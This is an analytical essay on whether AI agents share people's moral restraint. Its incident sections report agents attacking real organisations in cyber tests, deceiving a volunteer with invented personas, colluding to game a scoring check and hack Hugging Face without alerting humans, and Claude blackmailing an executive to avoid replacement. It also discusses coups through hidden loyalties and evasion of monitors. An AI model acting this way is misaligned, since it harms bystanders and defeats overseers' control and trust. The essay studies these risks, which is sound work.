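Listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, which makes it hard to attribute that cooperation to a conscience. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness. When they changed a few words in a way that greatly changed the meaning, the models' answers diverged from people's, even for a model trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

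Bin Tareaf's models were all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the largest models. Most of the human players were students in rich countries, and a model that differs from them isn't necessarily less moral.

Some evidence suggests that a more general tendency underlies the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied a small model, Llama 3.1, that normally gave away 46 per cent in the dictator game. When the instructions called it selfish, it gave 22 per cent, which isn't far below the human average. The researchers compared the model's internal activity under prompts that called it generous and prompts that called it selfish, and picked out the patterns that differed most. Strengthening or reversing those patterns changed how much the model gave, even when the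 prompt mentioned neither trait.

The same adjustment worked in other games. In the trust game, a player can send money to a partner in the hope of getting some back. The model normally sent 16 per cent of its money. It sent 43 per cent when the researchers pushed its activity in the generous direction and 3 per cent when they pushed it the other way. The adjustment hardly changed its answers to arithmetic puzzles.

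So something in this model affects how it treats others in several situations, as a person's character does, but one word in the instructions can halve its generosity. Patterns linked to words such as "split" and "zero" had a large effect on giving, while those linked to emotional words such as "hate" and "fun" had little. In this model at least, giving looks more like a learned rule about shares than like sympathy.

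### Dishonest orders

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 390 people write instructions for an agent who would report die rolls for them, with more money for higher numbers. Some asked for honest reports, and others asked for as much cheating as possible. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, and later tested three more models. In a second version, the agent filled in a tax return, and any income it hid reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

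People and models nearly always obeyed a request to be honest. When told to cheat fully, people complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing cost them money. The models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax return task. Some people might be more or less willing to cheat for a machine's owner, but the gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people and machines.

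The difference grows when a scheme needs several helpers. Suppose the director of a building firm needs five employees to go along with a fraud, and each decides independently. If each has a 40 per cent chance of complying, all five comply about 1 per cent of the time. For five AI agents, the figure is 8 per cent if each has a 60 per cent chance of complying, and 77 per cent if each has a 95 per cent chance. A director who replaced the employees with agents like these would be less likely to meet a refusal that stopped the fraud.

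Köbis and colleagues also tested reminders. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's request, helped more than a general statement that dishonesty is unfair. Developers can't write a separate ban for every possible lie, and most people don't need such specific bans.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. A die roll also has no obvious victim, so a model could reasonably treat it as a game. The models cheated less when the Red Cross stood to lose, which suggests they respond to some of the same things that restrain people.

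An earlier study by Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2023) came closer to Milgram's procedure. They had a version of GPT-3 write what each of 100 imaginary participants would do in Milgram's laboratory, and 75 of them went to 450 volts. But the model was predicting what people would do, and its training data probably included accounts of the original experiment. A more useful test would give a current model a harmful task to do itself, in a setting unlike Milgram's, and have someone in authority urge it to continue.

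People may not want honest agents either. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by its past reports, the participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. People affected by an agent's decisions are stricter. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) questioned 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, who judged a division of money less appropriate when a language model had made it on somebody's behalf, and found it more acceptable to reject a machine's offer. Informal enforcement might therefore apply to AI agents, if somebody notices what they do.

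### Real people on the other end

Developers train AI agents to complete tasks, so we can test an agent's restraint by seeing whether it will fail at a task rather than harm someone. This is a better test than games and die rolls, in which a model doesn't have to give up anything it has learned to pursue.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a test by accident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve practice exercises in breaking into computer systems. AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the attempts, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

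| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project. It used several invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look innocent. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

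These rates are rough. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the nine runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved weren't nine separate decisions to do so. The five other models averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of getting through nine runs without incident (0.79⁹ ≈ 0.12), so their clean record is weak evidence about any one of them.

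AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive strangers, and AISI says it previously wasn't clear that anyone needed to. An employer wouldn't normally think to tell a new employee not to invent colleagues and harass a volunteer.

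After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in 6 of 141,006 runs. That rate, about one in 23,500, isn't comparable with AISI's one in twelve, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and most of those may have offered little temptation to attack anyone.

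Anthropic had also told the models, wrongly, that they had no internet connection, so they had reason to think that everything they found was part of the exercise. How they behaved as evidence to the contrary appeared tells us more:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
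- Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. It had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the setting was staged, partly because the date was 2026.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's system, concluded that it had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

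Anthropic regards these incidents as more a failure of its test arrangements than of the models' values. That seems fair for the early part of each run, though Anthropic is judging its own product. The view is less convincing for what the models did after they had reason for doubt. Mythos 5 resolved its doubt in the way that let it continue, unlike the man in Milgram's laboratory who suspected a trick but refused anyway. Anthropic does say that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

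### Baseline, imitation or neither?

These results could be evidence of a moral baseline that sometimes fails, as it does in people. Agents stayed within bounds in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, and one of Anthropic's models stopped by itself. Milgram's participants failed far more often, but an experimenter was urging them on, and nobody urged Mythos 5 to deceive the volunteer.

Perhaps the models only imitate a baseline. That would explain why their generosity changes with a label, and why one of them used a human threshold where it made no sense. An imitation would protect people as well as a real baseline if it never failed, but it might fail in situations unlike anything the model has read. Researchers could test this by posing the same moral choice in settings that don't resemble any published experiment. A model with a baseline should choose much as before, while one that only imitates a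 baseline should show less restraint as the settings become stranger.

A bleaker possibility is that models hold back only when doing so barely lowers their chance of success. The experiments in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks point in that direction. Researchers could test this by making the honest route harder in steps while keeping the temptation the same. Suppose an agent always has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding by deceiving someone, while its chance of succeeding honestly falls from 90 per cent to 60, then 30. If it begins to deceive at 60, it is unwilling to give up 35 percentage points of success to stay honest. If it is still honest at 30, it is willing to give up 65. This would put a figure on its scruples, much as £900 did for the builder's. AISI's mistaken instructions created a crude version of this experiment, though there were too few runs to measure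 much.

The present evidence best fits a mixed picture, in which models know human norms well and usually follow them, but some drop this restraint too easily during a hard task. Mythos 5 could state what was wrong with its plan, as a psychopathic offender often can. But it also looked for a reason to think the plan was harmless, which is more like a meat-eater deciding that cows don't feel much. Models also differ a good deal, so there may be no single answer for all AI systems.

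### When the model suspects a test

All these readings rely on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 99 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 60 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises nine tests in ten, researchers will record a refusal rate of about 95 per cent, but the rate in real use will be 60 per cent.

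In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably a test. What the model wrote determined which group a run fell into, so the groups may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is large.

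A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Shooting people in a video game doesn't show how someone treats his neighbours, and an agent that thinks a company is part of an exercise may attack it without ill will. An agent can believe that part of a situation is real and part is a test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent that pressed the volunteer judged that the website was "genuinely real" but seems to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the test.

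Records of ordinary use would avoid some of these problems, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour there. But the public versions have filters, which Anthropic says would have blocked what its models did. A good record in ordinary use could therefore be due to the model's restraint or to the filters, and we can't tell which from the record alone.

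## Does it matter that people differ and copies of an AI system do not?

Even if AI agents held back from wrongdoing as often as people do, they might be more likely to fail together. The building director's human employees have different upbringings, debts and grudges, so even if most of them go along with his fraud, one may refuse, warn a customer or ring a newspaper. If his AI agents are copies of one model, whatever makes one copy go along may make them all go along. That would be a correlated failure, in which many decision-makers go wrong from a shared cause.

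### Twenty people and twenty copies

Suppose a plan needs 20 helpers, each with a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they are people who decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one exposes the plan is about 64 per cent. If they are copies of an AI system that always make the same decision, the chance of exposure stays at 5 per cent however many copies there are.

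Real copies are probably somewhere in between. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies with the same instructions can decide differently, but they share the tendency behind their decisions. Suppose a model either exposes such plans 10 per cent of the time or never does, and we think both equally likely. Any one copy then has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a plan, as before. With twenty copies, the chance that at least one exposes it is 88 per cent in the first case and zero in the second, which averages 44 per cent.

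| Helpers | Chance that somebody exposes the plan |
|---|---|
| 20 people who decide independently | 64% |
| 20 copies that share an unknown tendency (10% or never) | 44% |
| 5 different models with 4 copies each, where copies of a model decide alike | 23% |
| 20 copies that all decide alike | 5% |

In the second row, the correlation between any two copies is only about 0.05, on a scale where 1 means they always agree. Even a weak correlation between decisions can therefore do a lot of damage when there are many helpers.

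On average, one helper in 20 speaks up in every row. But with identical copies, either all 20 speak up or none does, and when they do, 19 of the 20 warnings are redundant.

Variety protects people best from plans that a single dissenter can stop. When stopping a plan takes many dissenters, identical copies can be safer. Suppose a coup fails only if at least 10 of 20 commanders refuse to join, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance of at least 10 refusals is about one in 90 million. If they are identical copies, they all make the same choice, so the chance is 5 per cent.

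### Who speaks up, and who refuses

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) report that employees exposed 17 per cent of 216 alleged frauds in large American companies, auditors 10 per cent and the main financial regulator 7 per cent. Journalists, industry regulators and others exposed the rest. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

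Money was a motive as well as conscience. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. As with undeclared wages, a reward may persuade even a helper with no scruples to come forward.

The same three economists later estimated that only about a third of large corporate frauds are discovered. If employees expose 17 per cent of the discovered frauds, they expose about 6 per cent of all frauds. If 20 employees know about a typical fraud, each has about a 0.3 per cent chance of exposing it, so the 5 per cent in the example is generous. But these figures leave out the frauds that never begin because the director can't find enough people he trusts to keep quiet.

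Soldiers have sometimes stopped a seizure of power by refusing orders. In April 1961 four retired French generals took control of Algiers to prevent Algerian independence. President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops in a broadcast not to obey them. Many conscripts heard him on their own radios and refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, but he went to prison, other officers led the troops in, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people.

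People's decisions aren't independent either. Soldiers share training, propaganda and fear, and only a minority of Battalion 101 avoided the shooting at Józefów. But people can copy refusal as well as obedience, as Milgram's participants did when two others in the "teacher" role refused to continue. The conscripts in Algeria could see that others were refusing.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

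Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check, because someone seizing power would need only AI systems that obey him, instead of soldiers, officials and technicians who might refuse.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI company could secretly build a loyalty into a system that no test detects and that takes effect only after an army has adopted the system. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers better than anyone who might resist.

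Copying matters because it can make a secret loyalty easier to spread. A plotter who wants to corrupt 10,000 soldiers must approach a great many people, any of whom could report him, but he may need to tamper with a military AI system only once to corrupt 10,000 copies of it. If that model also helps to train its successors, the loyalty could pass to them too.

An AI system could also be a stronger obstacle to a coup than a human army. If developers train it to refuse any part in one, and the training works, every copy will refuse, while a plotter can usually find some willing soldiers. Anthropic attempts this in its constitution for Claude. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately, because such plans used to need many people's cooperation. But it also tells Claude, for now, to more or less rule out unauthorised reporting of wrongdoing to outsiders. That is understandable,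 since a model that misjudged a situation could accuse thousands of innocent people, but it gives up much of the protection human leakers provide.

Whether this kind of refusal lasts depends on who can change the model. A general can't quickly change his soldiers' consciences, but he may be able to order a version of the AI system that has none. Davidson and colleagues therefore want independent audits for hidden loyalties, rules requiring official AI systems to follow the law, and several suppliers for the systems a state depends on.

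### How similar are different models?

Using several suppliers helps only if their models have different faults. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked models questions with no single right answer. For example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver", whichever company had built the model.

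It matters more that models make similar mistakes than that they use similar metaphors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one collection of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

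Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Models used to judge other models' answers favoured models similar to themselves. A company that has one AI system check another may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Models seem to differ more in their willingness to do harm than in knowledge and taste, which are what these studies measured. In AISI's tests, for example, Mythos 5 acted against real people much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks in which they came across evidence of staged misconduct. They found that how often agents reported it to outsiders varied widely between model families. Agents reported it less often when their task was more complex,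 and more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Perhaps a third of the exercises turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise asked for help by putting a message in the name of a folder there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

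Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from these messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report.

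The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the exercises. They wrongly believed that a scoring program would read their records and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet. On 11 July, hundreds of agents started breaking into the company's servers, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

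About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, but not all of the other 500 objected. Of the 533 agents already active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. The rest of the 500 must mostly have stopped running before the attack or found the board later. Before the attack, most activity on the board involved other ways of cheating, such as altering records or swapping the target program for an easier one.

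Few agents objected in any way that mattered. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the message board.

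### Did the agents fail because they were copies?

If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 1,100 (0.99⁷⁰⁰). So either their chances were much lower, or something they shared kept them all quiet. We can't tell which from their silence alone, because 700 unrelated people with almost no inclination to report would also have kept quiet.

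About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. An earlier message board had appeared by accident during that training, so the model may also have learned to look for message boards.

The agents also influenced each other. One noted that breaking into outside systems went beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many people in the traffic-light experiments also broke the rule after watching others break it. If twenty agents would each join only because the others had, a single early refusal might have changed the outcome, but the agents saw few refusals on a message board full of enthusiastic attackers.

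The agents were not simply selfish, either. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises but might help the others. One tried to put off such an experiment for two hours, then apparently gave in when another agent told it that the result could save hundreds. They seem to have had norms about helping each other, keeping promises and waiting for permission, but those norms did little to protect the company they were attacking.

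People didn't do especially well either. On 27 June a security alarm led OpenAI staff to agents that were using an earlier message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, after another alarm. The plan came to light through the victim and the alarms rather than through any participant.

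### When copies are safer than people

Copies of a reliable AI system do not include a dangerous minority, as a large group of people may. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing a dangerous machine, the chance that at least one of them will misuse it is about 63 per cent. If 1,000 copies each have the same 0.1 per cent chance but all decide alike, the chance that any of them will misuse it is still 0.1 per cent. A country might reasonably prefer identical, well-tested AI guards at a weapons store to human guards who include a few callous people and one who needs money.

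Copies are also easier to test than people. A model that resists 3,000 independent temptations without failing probably has a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, and the result applies to every copy. An employer who interviews one human guard learns much less about the next, and can't correct a fault in all of them overnight. But the model's result covers only temptations like those tested. If the model recognised the temptations as tests, or if somebody altered it afterwards, every copy could fail at once.

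This advantage therefore depends on good evidence about how the model behaves in real use and on strict control over who can change it. The people in charge also need a way to stop the system without relying on the same model.

### When copies behave differently

Copies that see different things and have different jobs may act differently. The agent that refused to attack Hugging Face was probably a copy of the same model as most of the attackers, so the difference must have come from its situation or from randomness in how the model chose its words. A commenter on a forum copy of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked for the refusing agent's name so that people could honour it. It might be more useful to find out what that agent had read before it refused, and whether other copies would also refuse after reading it.

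Some agents in the attack coordinated, some recruited and some wrote software, but their aims were much the same. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it.

The investigation showed what can happen when a model checks its own copies. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often accepted the attackers' point of view without question. For example, its analysis didn't make clear that an agent was acting maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under a harmless description. The investigators found no sign that the model was lying to protect its copies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

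A copy is more likely to act as a check if its only job is to find wrongdoing, if it can't talk to the agents it watches, and if it can easily reach a human. The agents in the July attack met none of these conditions. Even a copy that met all three would share any blind spot that comes from the model.

### When rival systems can check each other

A checker from another developer is less likely than another copy to miss the same things. Suppose 20 identical copies together have a 5 per cent chance of exposing a plan. Adding 20 more copies leaves the chance at 5 per cent. Adding one unrelated system with an even chance of noticing and reporting the plan raises it to about 52 per cent.

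The July attack doesn't test this idea well, because all the models came from OpenAI. It is still discouraging that two models trained differently from the research model didn't oppose it. GPT-5.6 Sol joined the research model instead of reporting it. On 19 July, agents from a third model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and, according to OpenAI, used them to regain control of the software store.

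Systems from rival companies would probably differ more, but companies train on much of the same text and sometimes on output from each other's models. The studies of errors suggest that their models also become more alike as they improve. Before relying on a rival system as a check, a buyer should test both systems with the same temptations and measure how often they fail together. If each fails in 10 per cent of cases and their failures are independent, both will fail in 1 per cent. If both fail in 8 per cent, the second system adds very little protection.

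Even very different systems can cooperate if they share an aim and can communicate. A rival system protects people best when it sees the evidence for itself, gains nothing from the other system's plan, and reports to someone with the authority and motive to act.

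## Could law and markets contain AI systems that lack the baseline?

Reporting a rogue AI system does little good unless someone can then punish it in a way that deters it. People have disputed whether law could deter machines without a conscience since at least 2009, when the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about whether robots respect the law than about what values the robots have.

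### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid and easily killed. Experts he met at a workshop were happy to have powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots had the right values. Hanson thought both groups were overlooking what mattered.

Hanson compared the choice to moving abroad. Someone forced to leave her country would look for a place that paid for her skills, sold things cheaply and kept thieves in check. She probably wouldn't choose it by surveying the inhabitants' values. Once robots are far more capable than people, we would be more like pensioners choosing where to retire. With few skills to sell, we would mainly need the locals to respect our savings. Hanson thought they might, if the same law protected us and kept the peace among them.

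His follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, argues that trade, contracts and treaties already let people live with foreigners who are very different from them. In his view, large-scale peace depends much more on making commitments and monitoring important acts than on empathy. Different tastes can even reduce conflict, since robots that preferred mountain views wouldn't outbid us for houses by the sea. He recommends that people and robots mix and share the same institutions.

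The pensioner's comfort depends a lot on how secure her property is. At 5 per cent interest, £10,000 grows to about £115,000 in fifty years. But if there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the locals will confiscate everything, her chance of still having it by then is only 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰). If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, her chance is 95 per cent. In real countries the risk is low partly because most of the locals would be ashamed to rob a pensioner. Hanson's foreigners share this moral baseline despite their unfamiliar customs.

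### Why wouldn't the strong rob the weak?

Katja Grace, who later founded the research group AI Impacts, at first doubted Hanson but then partly changed her mind. She described law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. The promise fails if members who hold most of the group's power agree to rob a weak minority, such as humans, and then carry on as before.

Grace saw two obstacles to a majority robbing a minority, neither of which requires anybody to have a conscience. Plotters must recruit a majority without being reported, and anyone they approach risks punishment for keeping quiet. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so every member has to wonder who will be robbed next. Compassion and conformity may protect minorities too, but robots might have less of either. To judge how much compassion matters, Grace considered groups that few people would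 mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought the law usually protected even them to some extent, though she hadn't looked into it extensively.

The fear of being robbed next is weakest when the robbers have an obvious place to stop. If they take only what belongs to humans, machines have little reason to worry. Grace therefore wanted a wide variety of robots and mixtures of human and robot, so that nobody could draw a clear line between the two, and she warned against separate laws for humans and robots. But the law currently draws that line by treating every AI system as property.

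Copying weakens the other obstacle to a plot, the risk that a participant will report it, because an AI system has less to fear from copies that share its aims. None of the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face told a human about the attack.

Grace also argued that outsiders can check whether a clever agent keeps rules more easily than they can check its values. For example, it is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but nearly impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is what ideal values would recommend. Most people also won't help build AI systems, so they would have to take the builders' word for the systems' values. She accepted that values would matter most if a single system quickly became powerful enough to control everything.

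This is a good reason to write rules for AI systems even if their developers promise that the systems are kind. But a rule that is easy to check restrains a system without a conscience only when somebody checks compliance.

### Letting AI systems earn a living

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argued for giving AI agents legal freedoms such as owning property and making contracts. Suppose an agent of roughly human ability wants as many paperclips as possible. If it can't own anything and its developer may delete it at any time, its best hope is to deceive people or escape. If it can earn money and buy paperclips openly, theft and fraud are no longer worth the risk, because getting caught would stop it from buying more. Barnett added that we would lose little by granting these freedoms if AI systems turned out to be aligned, since they could give us their earnings.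 He proposed the freedoms in addition to technical controls.

Steven Byrnes replied that letting AI systems own property was like ending burglary by giving the burglars our money. Wherever the law sets limits, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for a way to get it. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it is allowed to own property, but it might get still more by secretly starting a pandemic, since it can't fall ill.

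Byrnes imagined an AI that could double its wealth if certain people died, and that had a 40 per cent chance of getting caught if it killed them. If it would lose everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average (0.6 × 2), so it goes ahead. The authorities would need to catch more than half of such crimes to deter it. If the crime multiplied its wealth by ten, they would need to catch more than 90 per cent.

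Barnett thought people would retaliate against such an attack while they still had power. Once they had lost it, he said, AI systems would have little reason to harm them, just as hunter-gatherers rarely get in anybody's way today. That comparison isn't very comforting, because farmers and settlers took most hunter-gatherers' land simply by wanting it, without needing any particular wish to harm its owners. Barnett considered the similar case of wild animals and answered that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, but hunter-gatherers could negotiate too.

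The two also disagreed about why people behave well. Barnett thought people seldom plot against each other because they seldom gain from it. In his view, respect for contracts and banks is learned, not innate. People invented these institutions, kept them because they worked, and only then came to care about the rules. He therefore expected AI systems facing similar problems to adopt similar habits. He also argued that cheating spreads when people gain from it, as it did among students once ChatGPT could write their essays.

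Byrnes agreed that culture determines which norms people follow, but he thought an innate drive makes them care about following norms. He pointed out that most of us have no idea how to get away with a serious crime because we have never spent months trying to work it out.

Psychopathic people are good evidence for Byrnes. They grow up in the same culture as everyone else and mostly know its rules, but the rules don't motivate them. Language models are some evidence for Barnett, because they have no inherited drives but follow many human norms after learning from human text. However, they learned by imitating people who care about those norms, so their behaviour doesn't show that agents would come to respect contracts merely because contracts are useful.

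### A game between people and AI systems

A lawyer and a philosopher have worked out the case for legal rights in more detail. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat people as one player and a misaligned AI as the other. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or leave the other alone. The numbers show how much of what it wants each side gets:

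| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI expects an attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it expects peace, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. People face the same payoffs. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game the Greek inmates played.

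The law currently encourages conflict between AI systems and the companies that own them. A company can legally delete an AI whose goals only partly match its own and train a better one, and the police would help if the AI resisted. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects the company to switch it off.

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving the AI a right not to be deleted. Suppose that, with this right, an AI that obeys while people exploit it gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and people get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI now prefers obeying to attacking, and people still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so there is no war. But this result is fragile. If exploiting an obedient AI originally brought people 3,999 instead of 5,000, they would still have to give up more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, leaving them with less than the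 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will respect its right, because they would gain by violating it.

They have more hope for giving AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, since there might be no court left to enforce it. But ordinary contracts can work, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, whoever performs second would do best to cheat, so neither side would make the deal. If a court makes cheaters pay damages, then in their example an honest deal is worth 3 to each side and cheating is worth only 2. After 1,667 honest deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

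This assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just require more deals. But if each deal is worth *d* times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted more steeply would gain more by attacking, however many deals it could make.

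The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often the two sides trade. With one deal a day, the AI does better by trading than by attacking as long as it discounts the future by less than about 20 per cent a year. With one deal a month, that limit falls to about 0.7 per cent. An AI that expects to be replaced next year would discount the future much more than that, so it would do better by attacking unless it could make a great many deals quickly or keep its property after being replaced.

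The model also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, no matter how rich trade makes the two sides. In reality, attacking a richer victim would bring a larger prize.

Even if both sides are patient, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. Each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to trade. If lasting trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and suggest that granting rights by law would help each side expect peace.

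Trade also requires people to have something to sell. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because that half-hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to look after its computers, if its own computing time were valuable enough. But this argument fails if people use up whatever the AI is short of, such as electricity, because the AI may then do better by taking it from us than by hiring us.

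As evidence that trade prevents violence, Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded and which have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after getting the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. In both cases the people on each side had a moral baseline, so this evidence, like the argument from selfish people, doesn't show that trade would restrain AI systems that lack one.

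Their model also assumes that judges, police and soldiers will enforce the law by default. That may well be true of human officials, but Byrnes thinks it won't be true if AI systems take over their work.

### When nobody wants to enforce the rules

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that institutions work because about 99 per cent of people want to follow norms and to punish those who break them. If 99 per cent of judges and tax officials are honest, they can find and remove the rest. He expects no powerful future AI system to have this motive.

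Byrnes asks us to imagine designing a government on the assumption that anyone might be a thief. A householder buys a burglar alarm, but the installer might be a burglar. The alarm company has good reviews, but the reviewers might be working with it. The people who count the votes could sell them, and those with access to weapons could agree to stop paying taxes and raise everyone else's. The rules would have to hold even if their enforcers broke them and large groups plotted to replace them. Byrnes says no society has ever had such rules, and he calls inventing them "a pipe dream".

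His 99 per cent roughly matches the share of people who aren't psychopathic under a strict definition, but many of them still break rules when it suits them. In the traffic-light experiments, fewer than a quarter of participants would wait regardless of what others did or thought. Ordinary societies evidently manage with far fewer committed rule-followers than he suggests, at least in small matters.

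Many people keep a rule as long as most others keep it. This helps Byrnes's argument in one way, because if a large number of AI agents openly broke rules, these people might break them too.

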